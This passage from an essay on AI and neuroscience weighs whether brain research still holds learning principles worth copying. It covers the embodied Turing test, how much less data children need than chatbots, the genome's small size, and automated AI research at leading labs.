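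Other researchers think the brain still holds principles worth copying. In 2023 Zador and more than 20 colleagues, including Hawkins, Sejnowski and LeCun, called for AI research to aim at the sensorimotor abilities that animals share. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to behave like a real one. Byrnes argued in 2025 that the cortex uses a powerful and fairly simple learning method that AI researchers haven't yet found. A neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Michigan Public in 2024 that strategies from the fly's brain might help make AI more power-efficient. Sutton partly belongs in this group, since he said in 2025 that understanding a squirrel would take scientists most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

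Their best evidence is how little data people need. Even the small chatbot nanochat needed far more text than a child hears, and the leading models train on far more than nanochat did. Hinton's comparison doesn't address this because it concerns how much a model ends up knowing, and a model can know more than any person while still learning much less from each sentence.

If Zador is right that evolution did much of the learning in advance, most of what lets children learn so quickly must fit in the functional part of the genome. Children also learn from more than words, but the genome's small size is still a good reason to think that a compact design for learning from little data exists.

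It isn't a reason to think studying brains is the quickest way to find that design. Neuroscientists could look for it in the new maps, and Granier and colleagues have begun to search automatically through networks defined by short tables of cell types. But AI systems now do some of the research at the leading AI laboratories. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could look for better learning methods without reference to biology.
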